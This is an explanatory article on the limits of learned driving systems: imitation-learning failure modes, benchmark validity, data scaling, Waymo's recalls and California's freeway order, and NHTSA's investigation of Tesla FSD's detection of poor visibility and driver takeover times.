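A car can also get into a rare situation through its own small mistakes. A driving policy that learns by imitation trains on pairs of sensor readings and the human driver's next action. Suppose the trained policy steers a few centimetres further left than the human would have, so the next camera image shows the lane from a slightly unfamiliar position. Careful drivers keep to the middle of the lane, so the training data contains few images from that position and few examples of steering back. The policy is now a little more likely to make another mistake, which would take the car somewhere still less familiar. This process, called compounding error, can happen on a dry, empty road.

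Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out in 2010 how bad this can get, in a result that *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) restates. Let T be the number of decisions in a drive, and let ε be the probability that the policy departs from the teacher's choice in a situation the teacher would have reached. Count one point of cost for each bad decision. On average the policy makes εT such mistakes. In the worst case the car never gets back on track, so a single mistake spoils up to T decisions, and the expected cost can reach

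εT × T = εT²

up to a maximum of T, since there are only T decisions to spoil. If the policy has learned how to recover, each mistake costs only about one decision and the total is about εT.

For a policy that makes ten decisions a second and gets one in a thousand wrong, the worst cases are:

| Length of drive | Decisions (T) | Bad decisions, plain imitation | Bad decisions, with corrective data |
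|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 100 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 1 minute | 600 | 360 | 0.6 |
| 10 minutes | 6,000 | 6,000 (all of them) | 6 |

These figures are upper limits rather than forecasts, because a car has some room to spare in its lane, and the view from 10 centimetres off centre is usually close enough to the training data for the policy to handle.

The best-known way to collect corrective data is DAgger (dataset aggregation), which Ross and colleagues published in 2011. The policy drives, and engineers record the situations it gets into. An expert labels each situation with the right action, the engineers add these examples to the training data, and the cycle repeats. *DriveMLP* (2026), a driving paper, gives the resulting bound as Tε, where ε now measures mistakes in the situations that the policy itself reaches.

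Using DAgger on a public road would mean letting an unfinished policy drive into dangerous situations. Engineers therefore often shift recorded camera views to one side and label them with the steering that would bring the car back. Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?*, note that such methods reduce the problem without eliminating it. Expert corrections have limits too. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) cites a proof that, for a limited number of demonstrations, the worst-case error still grows with T² even if the learner can consult the expert at any time. Some mistakes also can't be undone, and even an expert couldn't stop a car that has braked too late on ice from sliding into the junction.

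### Learning the wrong cue

Imitation also goes wrong when a policy relies on a cue that accompanies the driver's action but doesn't cause it. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine identified this as a basic problem of the method in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019). *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) describes the standard example. The training images include the dashboard, where an indicator is lit whenever the driver is braking, so the policy learns to brake when the indicator is on. That rule fits the recordings very well, but the car can't use it to decide when to start braking, because the indicator comes on only afterwards.

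Felipe Codevilla and colleagues described a similar fault, called the inertia problem, in 2019. Suppose a car waits 30 seconds at a red light and records ten frames a second. In 299 of the 300 frames, the driver's next action is to stay stopped. A policy that receives the car's speed as input can therefore predict the driver's action correctly in 99.7% of these frames with the rule "if the speed is zero, stay stopped". A car that follows this rule won't move when the light turns green. Recording more red lights doesn't help much, because nearly all the new frames also show the driver staying stopped.

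A driving policy that receives several past frames can learn to infer what the driver did a moment ago and repeat it. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes this as the copycat problem. People rarely change their steering or braking much within a tenth of a second, so repeating the last action is nearly always right. It fails when the action has to change suddenly, such as when a child runs into the road.

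Researchers disagree about the cause. Some attribute the failures to the shift between the recorded situations and the ones the policy creates by acting, rather than to the policy confusing cause and effect. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) calls the problem unsolved under either explanation. Each version of the problem has needed its own fix, and no fix has been shown to work on another version. The general remedy, asking an expert as in DAgger, is expensive.

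### Why recorded drives make poor tests

The easiest way to test a driving policy is to replay a recorded drive. At each moment the policy outputs a path for the next few seconds, which is scored by its average distance from the path the human driver took. This test is called open-loop because the car never follows the policy's path, so the next image is always the recorded one. In a closed-loop test, usually run in a simulator, the car follows the policy's path and its actions change the images it receives next.

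Suppose a policy drifts left by 10 centimetres every second. In an open-loop test split into one-second segments, each segment starts from the human's position, so the error never exceeds 10 centimetres. In a closed-loop test, the car is a metre off course after ten seconds and probably over the lane line. Replaying a recorded drive also hides shortcuts. The recorded car pulls away from the red light whatever the policy does, and the policy's one mistake is hard to notice among 299 correct answers.

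*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that open-loop scores can also penalise a safe alternative to the human driver's path, such as passing an obstacle on the other side, and that the recorded traffic doesn't react to the car. According to *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026), the scores also reward paths that are close to the human's but hard for a real car to follow.

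Holtz and colleagues, who work at Mercedes-Benz and the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, produced a clear example of a hidden shortcut. Their model turns camera images into an overhead map of the scene, divided into cells that the driving policy can consult. With 10,000 cells, the policy often focused on distant or hidden places that had nothing to do with the traffic. The team suspected that it had memorised landmarks. They cut off the map's left and right edges, then merged neighbouring cells to leave the policy less to memorise. They tested each version on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short closed-loop routes in a simulator called CARLA:

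| Cells available to the driving policy | Routes completed without a violation | Average error on recorded drives |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 36% | 1.45 m |
| 6,000 | 42% | 1.53 m |
| 1,500 | 48% | 1.43 m |
| 375 | 57% | 1.43 m |
| 240 | 41% | 1.73 m |

Between the first row and the fourth, the success rate rose by 21 points while the error on recorded drives fell by 2 centimetres. The recorded test did reveal a problem with the last version, whose map was too coarse for driving.

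In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) at Bosch made a wider comparison using published scores. Across seven systems, the average distance from the human path was only weakly related to closed-loop driving performance. UniAD had the smallest error, 0.73 metres, but the second-lowest driving score. They also cite an earlier finding that a small network given only the car's speed and acceleration, with no camera images, could match the best open-loop results on the nuScenes dataset.

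Newer tests on recorded data do better. NAVSIM simulates the proposed path for four seconds and checks for collisions, leaving the road and slow progress. Across eight systems, its ranking agreed closely with the closed-loop ranking (a correlation of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement), though with so few systems this figure is rough. One exception was SafeDrive, which came third on NAVSIM but fifth in closed loop, where it was penalized for slowness because it drove cautiously. Closed-loop scores also have faults. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) questions whether Bench2Drive's check for passenger comfort still measures comfort, since its thresholds come from recordings of expert drivers.

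### How much worse are the scores on rare scenes?

*DriveZero* (2026) reports the first end-to-end model to beat the human driver's score of 94.8 out of 100 on the ordinary scenes of the NAVSIM benchmark. The same model scored 57.1 on the benchmark's hard scenes, even with extra simulated training data. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, lists similar gaps for SpanVLA, which scored 86.4 on the ordinary scenes and 40.1 on the hard ones, and EponaV2, which scored 88.9 and 52.0. The hard test also checks how the model continues from where its first plan would have taken it, so the gap reflects compounding error as well as the rarity of the scenes.

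*Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined 151 of Waymo's rare scenes. Reviewers compared each planned path with the human driver's and judged whether it added a danger. They found an added danger in 65% of scenes for Poutine, a planner the researchers had rebuilt from its published description, and in 51% for another planner, RAP. Poutine's paths were closer to the human's on average (2.44 metres against 2.62), so the distance score ranked the two planners in the wrong order.

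The reviewers counted any plausible future risk, so those percentages are not crash rates. The largest category was poor-quality driving. A collision risk appeared in 17% of Poutine's paths and 9% of RAP's. These are still high figures for planners that were among the best on Waymo's benchmark.

### Does more data shrink the tail?

A model that has learned to steer around mattresses and ladders may also steer around a sofa it has never encountered, so it may not have to learn each kind of rare event separately, as the long-tail calculation assumes. If so, learning to handle 10,000 kinds of event might require learning only a few hundred things, and a large enough fleet could learn them all. This is the main argument for scale, and it supports Tesla's bet on data from its customers' driving.

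The best published evidence that training with more computing power reduces driving failures comes from Waymo. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained models of increasing size on up to 447,000 hours of human driving, then ran them in closed-loop simulation. They counted a failure whenever the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human had. Failures fell steadily as the computing power used in training grew, roughly along a power law. Baniodeh and colleagues argue that earlier studies found no link between open-loop and closed-loop results because they compared models of different designs, whereas theirs changed only the scale.

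The curve flattened towards a minimum, though, which may reflect the limits of the data or the unpredictability of people. The models also received a ready-made description of the scene instead of raw sensor data. The study therefore shows that scale improves decisions about correctly perceived traffic, but not that it helps a car recognise a horse-drawn cart.

*Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naumann, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study at NVIDIA, found much less benefit from more data. The team trained a simple camera-based model on between 16 and 8,192 hours of driving. Its open-loop error kept falling throughout, but in closed-loop simulation the distance it drove before leaving the road stopped improving at 256 hours of data, at about 1 kilometre. Neither a larger planning component nor altered training images changed this plateau. The team attributed it partly to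 compounding error, which more recordings of good driving do little to reduce. However, the closed-loop test consisted of two quiet highway scenarios where the car mainly had to keep its lane. The team also estimated that cutting the open-loop error by another 5% would take 273,000 more hours, though that is less than Waymo used, and a larger network needed only about 3,000 hours to match the small one's best error.

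The design of the model may explain part of the disagreement. A planner that outputs a single path tends to average the drivers it copies. If half of them pass a stopped van and half wait behind it, the average path clips the van. Holtz and colleagues compared such a planner with a diffusion model, which generates a path from the whole range of human choices. The single-path planner's gains slowed after about 8,000 training scenes, while the diffusion model kept improving at the same rate up to the largest dataset. With more data, their system also learned to make way for an emergency vehicle coming up behind. This is good evidence that more data can teach uncommon skills. But Bench2Drive contains 44 kinds of scenario, and public roads are not limited to a fixed set.

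The choice of data matters as well as the amount. *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems* (Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much each type of driving data improved a planner's score, then added whichever type helped most. This method beat other selection methods with up to 80% less data. *OpenLongTail* (2026), which turns ordinary videos into training scenes, likewise found that extra data helped most when it resembled the rare events in question. Both results favour companies that can search a large fleet's records for the right scenes. Neither approach helps with events that nobody has recorded or thought to look for.

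Koopman doubts that training reliably fixes even the known cases. He cites a March 2026 Wired report about a school district that tried and failed to help Waymo train its cars to stop for school buses. He suspects that end-to-end training makes bad behavior hard to correct, though he says the cause is unclear. He thinks handling enough rare situations for cars to drive without human help is "easily a decade away", if it is possible at all. Waymo's scaling curve doesn't refute him, because it counts failures across all test scenes together, and a model could improve steadily on that measure while still driving past stopped school buses.

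## Where have driverless cars failed on public roads?

The school bus incidents that Koopman mentions are part of a record of failures that has grown quickly since late 2025. Most of it concerns Waymo, which has the largest American fleet and must report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. These reports are called recalls, although no car goes back to a garage. Waymo owns all its cars and usually corrects a fault by sending them new software or keeping them off certain roads. A recall's size is the number of cars with the faulty system, not the number that made a mistake.

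Waymo filed five recalls between December 2025 and November 2026:

| Filed | Situation | Cars | Incidents behind the recall | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Stopped school buses | 3,067 | 12 citations | New software |
| May 2026 | Flooded roads | 3,791 | One car in floodwater | Restrictions by weather and place |
| June 2026 | Freeway road works | 3,871 | At least 13 cars in closed areas | New software, better tracking of planned closures |
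| November 2026 | Closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | 11 cars in closed lanes | No freeway driving for now |
| November 2026 | Police directing traffic | 4,488 | At least one collision | New software |

Earlier recalls concerned a towed vehicle whose movement the software could predict wrongly, and poles to which the cars responded badly.

A failure like these can begin in perception, if the car doesn't detect the hazard. It can also begin later, if the car detects everything but misunderstands the situation, or if the driving policy lacks a rule or ranks its rules in the wrong order. Waymo left the cause blank on NHTSA's form in the school-bus, flood and June road-works reports, but the descriptions of the defects give some evidence of it.

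### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Some Waymo cars stopped or began to stop for such buses, then drove on too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted, attributes this to software released in August 2025 that used a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. Waymo designs its cars not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as being in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, so the car moved off.

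The cameras worked, but the car misinterpreted the situation, and its driving policy then prioritised getting out of the way over staying put. The rule against blocking buses predated the August release and had not caused this behaviour before. A change to prediction had altered how the car drove in a situation the engineers probably did not have in mind.

Waymo sent out a correction between 5 and 17 November 2025. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions. Schools counted more violations. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports 19 in Austin, and The Truth About Cars' *Waymo Issues Recall Over Software Allowing For Illegal Maneuvers* reports 20 there and at least six in Atlanta. The counts differ partly because Waymo included only the citations it linked to this one fault. NHTSA's investigation covered passing any bus that is about to load,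 is loading, is finishing or has its arm out. This broader definition would include a car that never stopped.

The violations continued after the correction, and in mid-November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering nearly 3,000 cars, into whether the correction had failed. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the correction. The rate of violations could still have fallen sharply, because the faulty software was in wide use for about two months and the corrected software for about a year. But the later violations mean that the August change was not the whole problem.

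The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious transport accidents, is also examining an incident in January 2026 in which Waymo cars passed a stopped school bus. That month, a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Both agencies are investigating that crash.

### Floods

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo wrote that the car detected water that might be impassable and "proceeded at reduced speed". Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalling 3,900 Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Closed Construction Zones* (2026) places the event in San Antonio during extreme weather and reports no injuries.

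The car therefore detected the water but may not have measured its depth, since cameras and lidar mostly register the surface and not the road underneath. Depth matters because a car floats once it displaces its own weight in water. A 2.2-tonne car with a watertight underside of 8 square metres floats when the water rises about 28 centimetres above the underside. At half that height, the tyres carry only half the car's weight and have half their usual grip.

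A cautious driver who can't judge the depth of the water turns around. Waymo described the defect as a car that "may slow but not stop" on faster roads, so the fault looks like a decision made under uncertainty. The report doesn't explain why speed mattered, but the software may have weighed the danger of the water against the risk of being hit from behind after a sudden stop on a fast road. The report also doesn't give the depth of the water or the software's estimate of how likely it was that the car could not get through.

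Waymo responded the same day with weather controls and map changes that restricted where and when its cars drove if floods were likely. This was an interim remedy, and NHTSA replied that Waymo still had to describe a final one in an amended report. A month later, Waymo suspended its service in Atlanta because of floods.

Waymo has continued to handle floods mainly by avoiding them. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026) reports that it suspended service in the San Francisco Bay Area on Wednesday 18 November because of heavy rain and local flooding. It paused again at 4 a.m. the following Monday, before the storms arrived. Waymo cited forecasts of severe rain, the highest tides of the year and public safety warnings, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). The mayor had asked residents to avoid nonessential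 travel. Pausing service protects passengers from forecast floods but not from a burst water main or a sudden downpour.

### Road works

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. On 11 April 2026, one of its cars drove past signs closing a ramp in Phoenix and into a planned construction zone. Five more did the same on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars responded to closures.

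On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Elliot Slade, a passenger quoted by The Washington Times (2026), said the car "started freaking out" as the lanes merged. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a couple whose car sped through a construction zone in May while police chased it.

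Waymo's description covers two different faults. The first is failing to recognise a construction zone, which is a problem with perception or with understanding the scene. The second is recognising the zone but entering it to avoid something else, which is a problem with the order of the car's priorities that better recognition would not fix. The Phoenix cars seem to have had the first fault, since they did not recognise the ramp signs. The report doesn't establish which fault the Bay Area cars had, or how many of the seven had each.

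Waymo pulled its cars off freeways again on 19 May, decided on a recall on 8 June and began updating software on 16 June. The update addressed both faults and made the cars slow down when they detected that they might be in a construction zone. Waymo also changed its operations to track planned closures better and to let remote staff help more if a car entered one. It began returning to freeways on 25 June and finished updating the cars by 29 June.

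Rivers and Wilkins report no closed-lane incidents for the next three months. Eight followed between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo then made an update meant to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to its November filing, quoted by Wilkins. Three days later, on 9 November, three cars drove into freeway lanes marked as closed with cones. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the eleven incidents. It filed a new recall covering 4,488 cars on 19 November. Rivers reported on 30 November that the recall still had no final remedy.

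Waymo's reports list 24 cars entering closed areas between April and November, but these mistakes were not all independent. Five happened on one day in April, seven on one day in May and three on one day in November. Every car in a fleet runs much the same software, so if one car misreads a layout of cones, the next will probably misread it too. Human drivers make more varied mistakes, and one driver's wrong turn into a closed lane doesn't make a driver an hour later more likely to do the same.

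### Why did the June fix not hold?

Eight incidents occurred in the 37 days from 1 October. At that rate, there would have been about 21 in the 98 days between the return to freeways and the end of September, so chance is a poor explanation for the apparent absence of incidents in that period. If there really were none, something changed in the autumn. But Waymo may have started counting on 1 October for the new recall, in which case the fix might never have worked as well as it seemed.

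The June recall covered only the fifth generation of Waymo's driving system, because the other cars could not drive on freeways without a driver. The November recall also covers the sixth generation. The newer cars, which have different sensors, may have encountered closed lanes that the June update had prepared only the older cars to handle. This is a guess, because neither Wilkins nor Rivers divides the incidents by generation.

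A later software release might also have undone part of the fix, much as a new prediction method made an old rule malfunction in the school-bus fault. Waymo regularly sends its cars new releases, and engineers can test each one only in situations they have thought of.

The variety of road works is a more likely explanation than any of these. Crews arrange cones, barrels, signs and lorries differently at every site, and move them during the night. The June update corrected the errors that appeared in two cities over about five weeks. The next failures would then come from layouts the engineers had not yet seen, as with Koopman's second imaginary car. Tracking planned closures doesn't solve this either, because a crew may close a different lane from the one it announced.

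The autumn incidents don't prove this explanation. If it is correct, the October layouts differed from those in April and May, but the published accounts don't describe the layouts in enough detail to check. If the layouts were the same, a failed or reversed fix would be more likely.

### Police directing traffic

The other November recall followed a collision at a junction where an officer was directing traffic. According to Claims Journal, the Waymo car followed the officer's directions, but something then temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, two weeks before it announced the recall.

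The car could recognize the officer's gesture, but it did not treat the instruction as still in force once the officer was out of sight. A human driver assumes that an officer hidden by a passing bus is still directing the junction. Software that decides mainly from what it can currently detect may go back to obeying the traffic light. This explanation is inferred from a short description, which omits what the car hit and whether anyone was hurt.

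A few days after that update, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 in the Bay Area tried to pass a traffic break. In a traffic break, highway patrol cars turn on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes, holding traffic back so that crews can clear debris or a crash ahead (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*). According to Rivers, the Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder to get past before police blocked it.

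Hogan had never heard of a traffic break before moving to California, but slowed down and stayed behind the police cars. The rule isn't posted on signs, so drivers have to work out what the officers want. The Waymo probably detected the patrol cars, since it steered around them, but it seems to have treated them as slow traffic. The June update had improved the response to emergency vehicles only when a car detected that it might be in a construction zone, but a traffic break can happen on an open freeway.

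Hogan expects Waymo to solve such cases "recall by recall". This has worked for some faults, but the problems with school buses and closed lanes both recurred after a recall.

### California's freeway order

On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) restricted Waymo's permits for deployment and driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The DMV concluded that Waymo's driverless freeway operations "pose an imminent hazard to public safety" because the company's cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones with workers and equipment present.

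KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) attributes the order partly to three cars entering a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, which matches the 9 November incident in Waymo's recall, and partly to the attempt to pass the traffic break. Jonathan Groveman, a DMV spokesperson, stressed that both happened after the restrictions and corrections that followed the May incidents. The order therefore rests as much on the failure of the earlier fix as on the new events.

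Waymo did not dispute the incidents, but told ABC News that they had caused no injuries or collisions and that it was working with the DMV to resume freeway driving (*Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents*, 2026). It also stopped freeway rides in its other markets to evaluate its performance. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) quotes the company describing the incidents as "recent freeway construction zone encounters".

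The absence of injuries is weak evidence of safety. Workers in a closed lane expect no traffic, and a car may pass through an empty stretch many times before it meets someone standing there. Eleven incidents without a collision are compatible with a fairly high risk. If each had carried a one in ten chance of hitting somebody, there would still have been about a 31% chance that none did.

To have the restriction lifted, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road. The reported terms don't specify a number of test miles or a maximum error rate, so the DMV has a lot of discretion over how much evidence is enough. By the end of November, Waymo was still working on the remedy, and its cars remained off freeways across the country.

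## Can the car tell that it can no longer drive safely, and what does it do then?

Waymo's staff decided when to take its cars off freeways and out of storms. Staff can't do that for a bank of fog on a single bridge, so the car itself has to detect that it can no longer drive safely. Engineers call the software that does this "degradation detection". It has to give a warning early enough for the car or its driver to respond, and a safe response has to be available.

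### How software judges its own limits

The simplest checks are on the sensors. A camera that stops sending images is easy to detect. Dirt on the lens is harder, but software can look for a patch that stays blurred while the rest of the scene moves. A car with a stored map can also estimate visibility. If the map places a road sign 80 metres ahead and the lidar first detects it at 25, the lidar has lost about two thirds of the range it needs. The car can also compare different types of sensor. If radar detects a solid object where the camera shows empty road, at least one of them is wrong. A camera-only car can compare overlapping cameras, but this may miss fog, which whitens all their images alike.

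A sensor can pass every check while the neural network misreads its data. One way to catch this is to train several networks on the same data from different random starting points and compare their answers. Suppose five networks estimate the probability that a shape is a van. On a clear day they might give 0.95, 0.90, 0.97, 0.93 and 0.96, and in fog 0.9, 0.2, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.7. The disagreement in fog shows that the estimates are unreliable, which a car running only the first network would miss because that network gives at least 0.9 both times. Running five networks takes about five times the computing power, and because they share training data, they can all make the same mistake, such as reporting an empty road when something is there.

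Another approach measures how far an input lies from the training data. Inside the network, each image becomes a list of numbers, x. Engineers record the average of these lists over the training data, μ, and their covariance, Σ, which describes how much the numbers vary and how they vary together. The Mahalanobis distance D of a new image is given by

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to a small departure in a number that hardly varies. When D exceeds a chosen threshold, the software treats the image as unfamiliar.

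An unfamiliar input isn't necessarily dangerous, though. A lorry with a strange mural on its side may produce a large D and be harmless. Low sun may produce a small D even while it blinds the camera, because it is common in the training data. A car therefore needs the sensor checks as well as a test for unfamiliar input.

SegmentMeIfYouCan, a public benchmark from 2021, tests how well software picks out unusual objects in road images. Each detector is set to flag 95% of the pixels that belong to such objects, and is then scored on the share of ordinary pixels it wrongly flags. The simplest method, which treats low softmax confidence as a warning sign, wrongly flagged about 72% of them. Within about two years the best methods got below 5%, helped by training images with unrelated objects pasted in. But every image in the test contains something unusual, and ordinary driving contains very little,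 so false alarms are a much bigger problem on the road.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose one minute of driving in 1,000 is degraded, and a detector catches 95% of those minutes and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In 100,000 minutes, it would catch 95 of the 100 degraded ones and wrongly flag 999 of the 99,900 good ones, so only about 9% of its 1,094 alarms would be correct. Someone who drives an hour a day would get about four false alarms a week.

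Engineers can move the threshold, at a price. The first and third rows here use invented but plausible settings:

| Setting | Degraded minutes caught, of 100 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive (catches 99%, wrongly flags 5%) | 99 | 4,995 | 2% |
| Middle (95%, 1%) | 95 | 999 | 9% |
| Strict (70%, 0.1%) | 70 | 100 | 41% |

The strict setting is the most pleasant to drive with, but it misses 30 of the 100 dangerous minutes. Waiting to see whether a warning persists also removes false alarms, but at 65 mph the car travels 58 metres during a two-second wait.

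The acceptable number of false alarms depends on how the car responds to them. Slowing by 10 mph unnecessarily is a minor annoyance, but stopping unnecessarily on a freeway can kill someone. A sensible design might therefore slow the car on weak evidence that it can no longer drive safely, and stop it only on strong evidence.

### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

Tesla built its degradation detection system when it began removing radar from its cars in 2021, and the federal road safety regulator has been investigating the system since 2024. The investigation stems from a death on 28 November 2023, after several cars had crashed in blinding sun on an Arizona highway. Johna Story, 71, got out of her vehicle to help direct traffic around them, and a Tesla Model Y running Full Self-Driving (FSD) hit her at high speed, according to Transport Topics' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal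 2023 FSD crash in Arizona*. Futurism describes footage of the car driving into the sunset and veering left in response to a man waving it down, moments before the collision. Story's daughter sued Tesla and the driver, and the lawsuit ended in a settlement on undisclosed terms.

The earlier crashes suggest that human drivers had also failed to cope with the glare, so Story's death alone doesn't prove that cameras handle it worse than eyes do. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), which opened the case on 17 October 2024, covering four crashes and about 2.4 million vehicles, described the problem as a failure to react appropriately to poor visibility. By 2026 the agency had narrowed this to a failure to detect the degraded state and warn the driver.

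NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026 and extended it to 3,203,754 vehicles. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) counts nine crashes, one of them fatal and another causing injury. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not alert the driver, until immediately before impact. Tesla's files showed more crashes of this kind, and in each one FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

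Tesla began developing an update to the detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the Arizona death to NHTSA and seven months after the crash. It estimates that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. That is a weak result even on Tesla's own analysis, because affecting a crash does not necessarily mean preventing it, and the estimate does not include the other six. NHTSA is concerned about both the original and the updated system, and in March it still did not know when Tesla had sent out the update or to which cars. It was also examining six more recent incidents.

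The count of nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles may be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that gaps in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes consistently. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) opened a separate audit of Tesla crash reports that arrived several months or more after the crashes. Calculating a crash rate would also require knowing how many miles FSD drives in glare and fog.

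NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July with 24 requests, asks about the trade-off in the table above. The agency wants the detector's counts of correct alarms, false alarms and misses, its thresholds, and the number of training examples with fog, glare and dust. It also wants to know every change since April 2023 that reduced needless braking in poor visibility, and whether each change made the system miss more real hazards. Another request concerns a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Tesla may have softened the alert because it sounded too often for no reason, in which case the update made false alarms less annoying without making the detector more accurate.

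The request that drew the most attention concerns an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considers relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of using cameras alone. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026) takes the title as a sign that Tesla knew radar would catch what cameras miss. That is a guess based only on the title, and Electrek concedes that it doesn't know what the document contains.

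Tesla had until 12 August to answer NHTSA's 24 requests, with penalties of up to $27,874 a day if it failed to. On 5 August it asked to move the deadline for eight of them to 23 September, and the agency agreed the next day, according to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). The eight include the requests about "Radar Saves Us", details of each crash, and the changes that reduced needless braking. The requests about the softened alert and the detector's error counts kept the August deadline. NHTSA ends an engineering analysis by either closing the case or pressing for a recall.

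### Tesla's answer

Tesla's main defence is that the driver is the safeguard. According to NHTSA, Tesla describes FSD as a Level 2 system that needs a fully attentive driver at all times. Its owner's manuals also tell drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. On this view, a warning is helpful but not essential, because an attentive driver can already see the fog.

Tesla also says it has improved the cameras. In April 2025 it told investors that "direct photon counting" stops glare from impairing its system. NHTSA noted this claim in its closing summary of the first stage but did not endorse it. The method gives the network raw readings from the camera's sensor instead of a processed picture. This can save detail that processing throws away, but it can't recover detail from a pixel that has already reached its maximum. A year later, executives said Tesla had changed the cameras on older vehicles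 to address the problem.

Relying on an attentive driver has two weaknesses. A driver can see that the sun is low but needs the alert to know whether it is impairing the cameras, because the car may go on steering smoothly until it hits something. Tesla has also encouraged people to trust the system in these conditions. Its posts listed in NHTSA's July letter include the statement that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". When a user asked whether he could text while using it, Elon Musk replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". In a message to Tesla, Topka (2025), who directs NHTSA's defects office, objected to a feature that promoted FSD to drowsy drivers, the people least able to supervise it.

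### How long people take to take over

At 65 mph a car covers 29 metres a second, so a warning two seconds before an obstacle leaves about 58 metres. With the brakes fully on, the car needs about 54 metres to stop on a dry road. A driver who takes three seconds to react travels 87 metres before braking, so the warning has to come at least 141 metres before the obstacle, or about 173 metres on a wet road.

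An average driver needs about three seconds to take over, according to a 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies by Zhang and colleagues. Drivers took longer when they were holding a phone or another device, and responded faster when the request came as a sound or vibration instead of only a visual signal. Removing the chime from a visibility alert goes against that finding.

Takeover times vary widely around the average. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people in a simulator at 70 mph to take over in non-emergency conditions, and they took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. The slowest would have travelled about 800 metres in that time. Putting a hand on the wheel is also only the first step in taking control. In a 2013 experiment by Gold and colleagues, drivers given five seconds' notice of an obstacle reacted faster than those given seven but drove worse, checking their mirrors less and braking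 hard more often. Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again.

These experiments took place in simulators, where nobody can get hurt and participants expect something to happen. Most also let people look away and then clearly asked them to take over, as a Level 3 car does. UN rules for such cars give the driver at least ten seconds before the car starts to stop by itself, and a car at 65 mph travels 290 metres in that time. In the Tesla crashes, any alert came just before impact, and no study of takeover times suggests that people can respond to a warning that late.

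### Where should a car stop?

A driverless car has no driver to take over when it can't continue a trip, so it must reach a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. Stopping in its lane requires little more than working brakes. Pulling onto the shoulder requires a clear view of the next lane and the shoulder, and leaving the freeway to park requires most of the system to be working. More failures leave fewer of these options, so driverless cars usually have backup brakes, steering and computers.

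"Minimal" means the least risk available, and that risk can still be considerable. A stopped car on a city street may block a fire engine. Popa (2026), in *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference*, reports that driverless cars had been driving into emergency scenes and blocking ambulances, and that NHTSA wanted solutions by the end of July. Needless stops also add up across a fleet that drives millions of miles a week.

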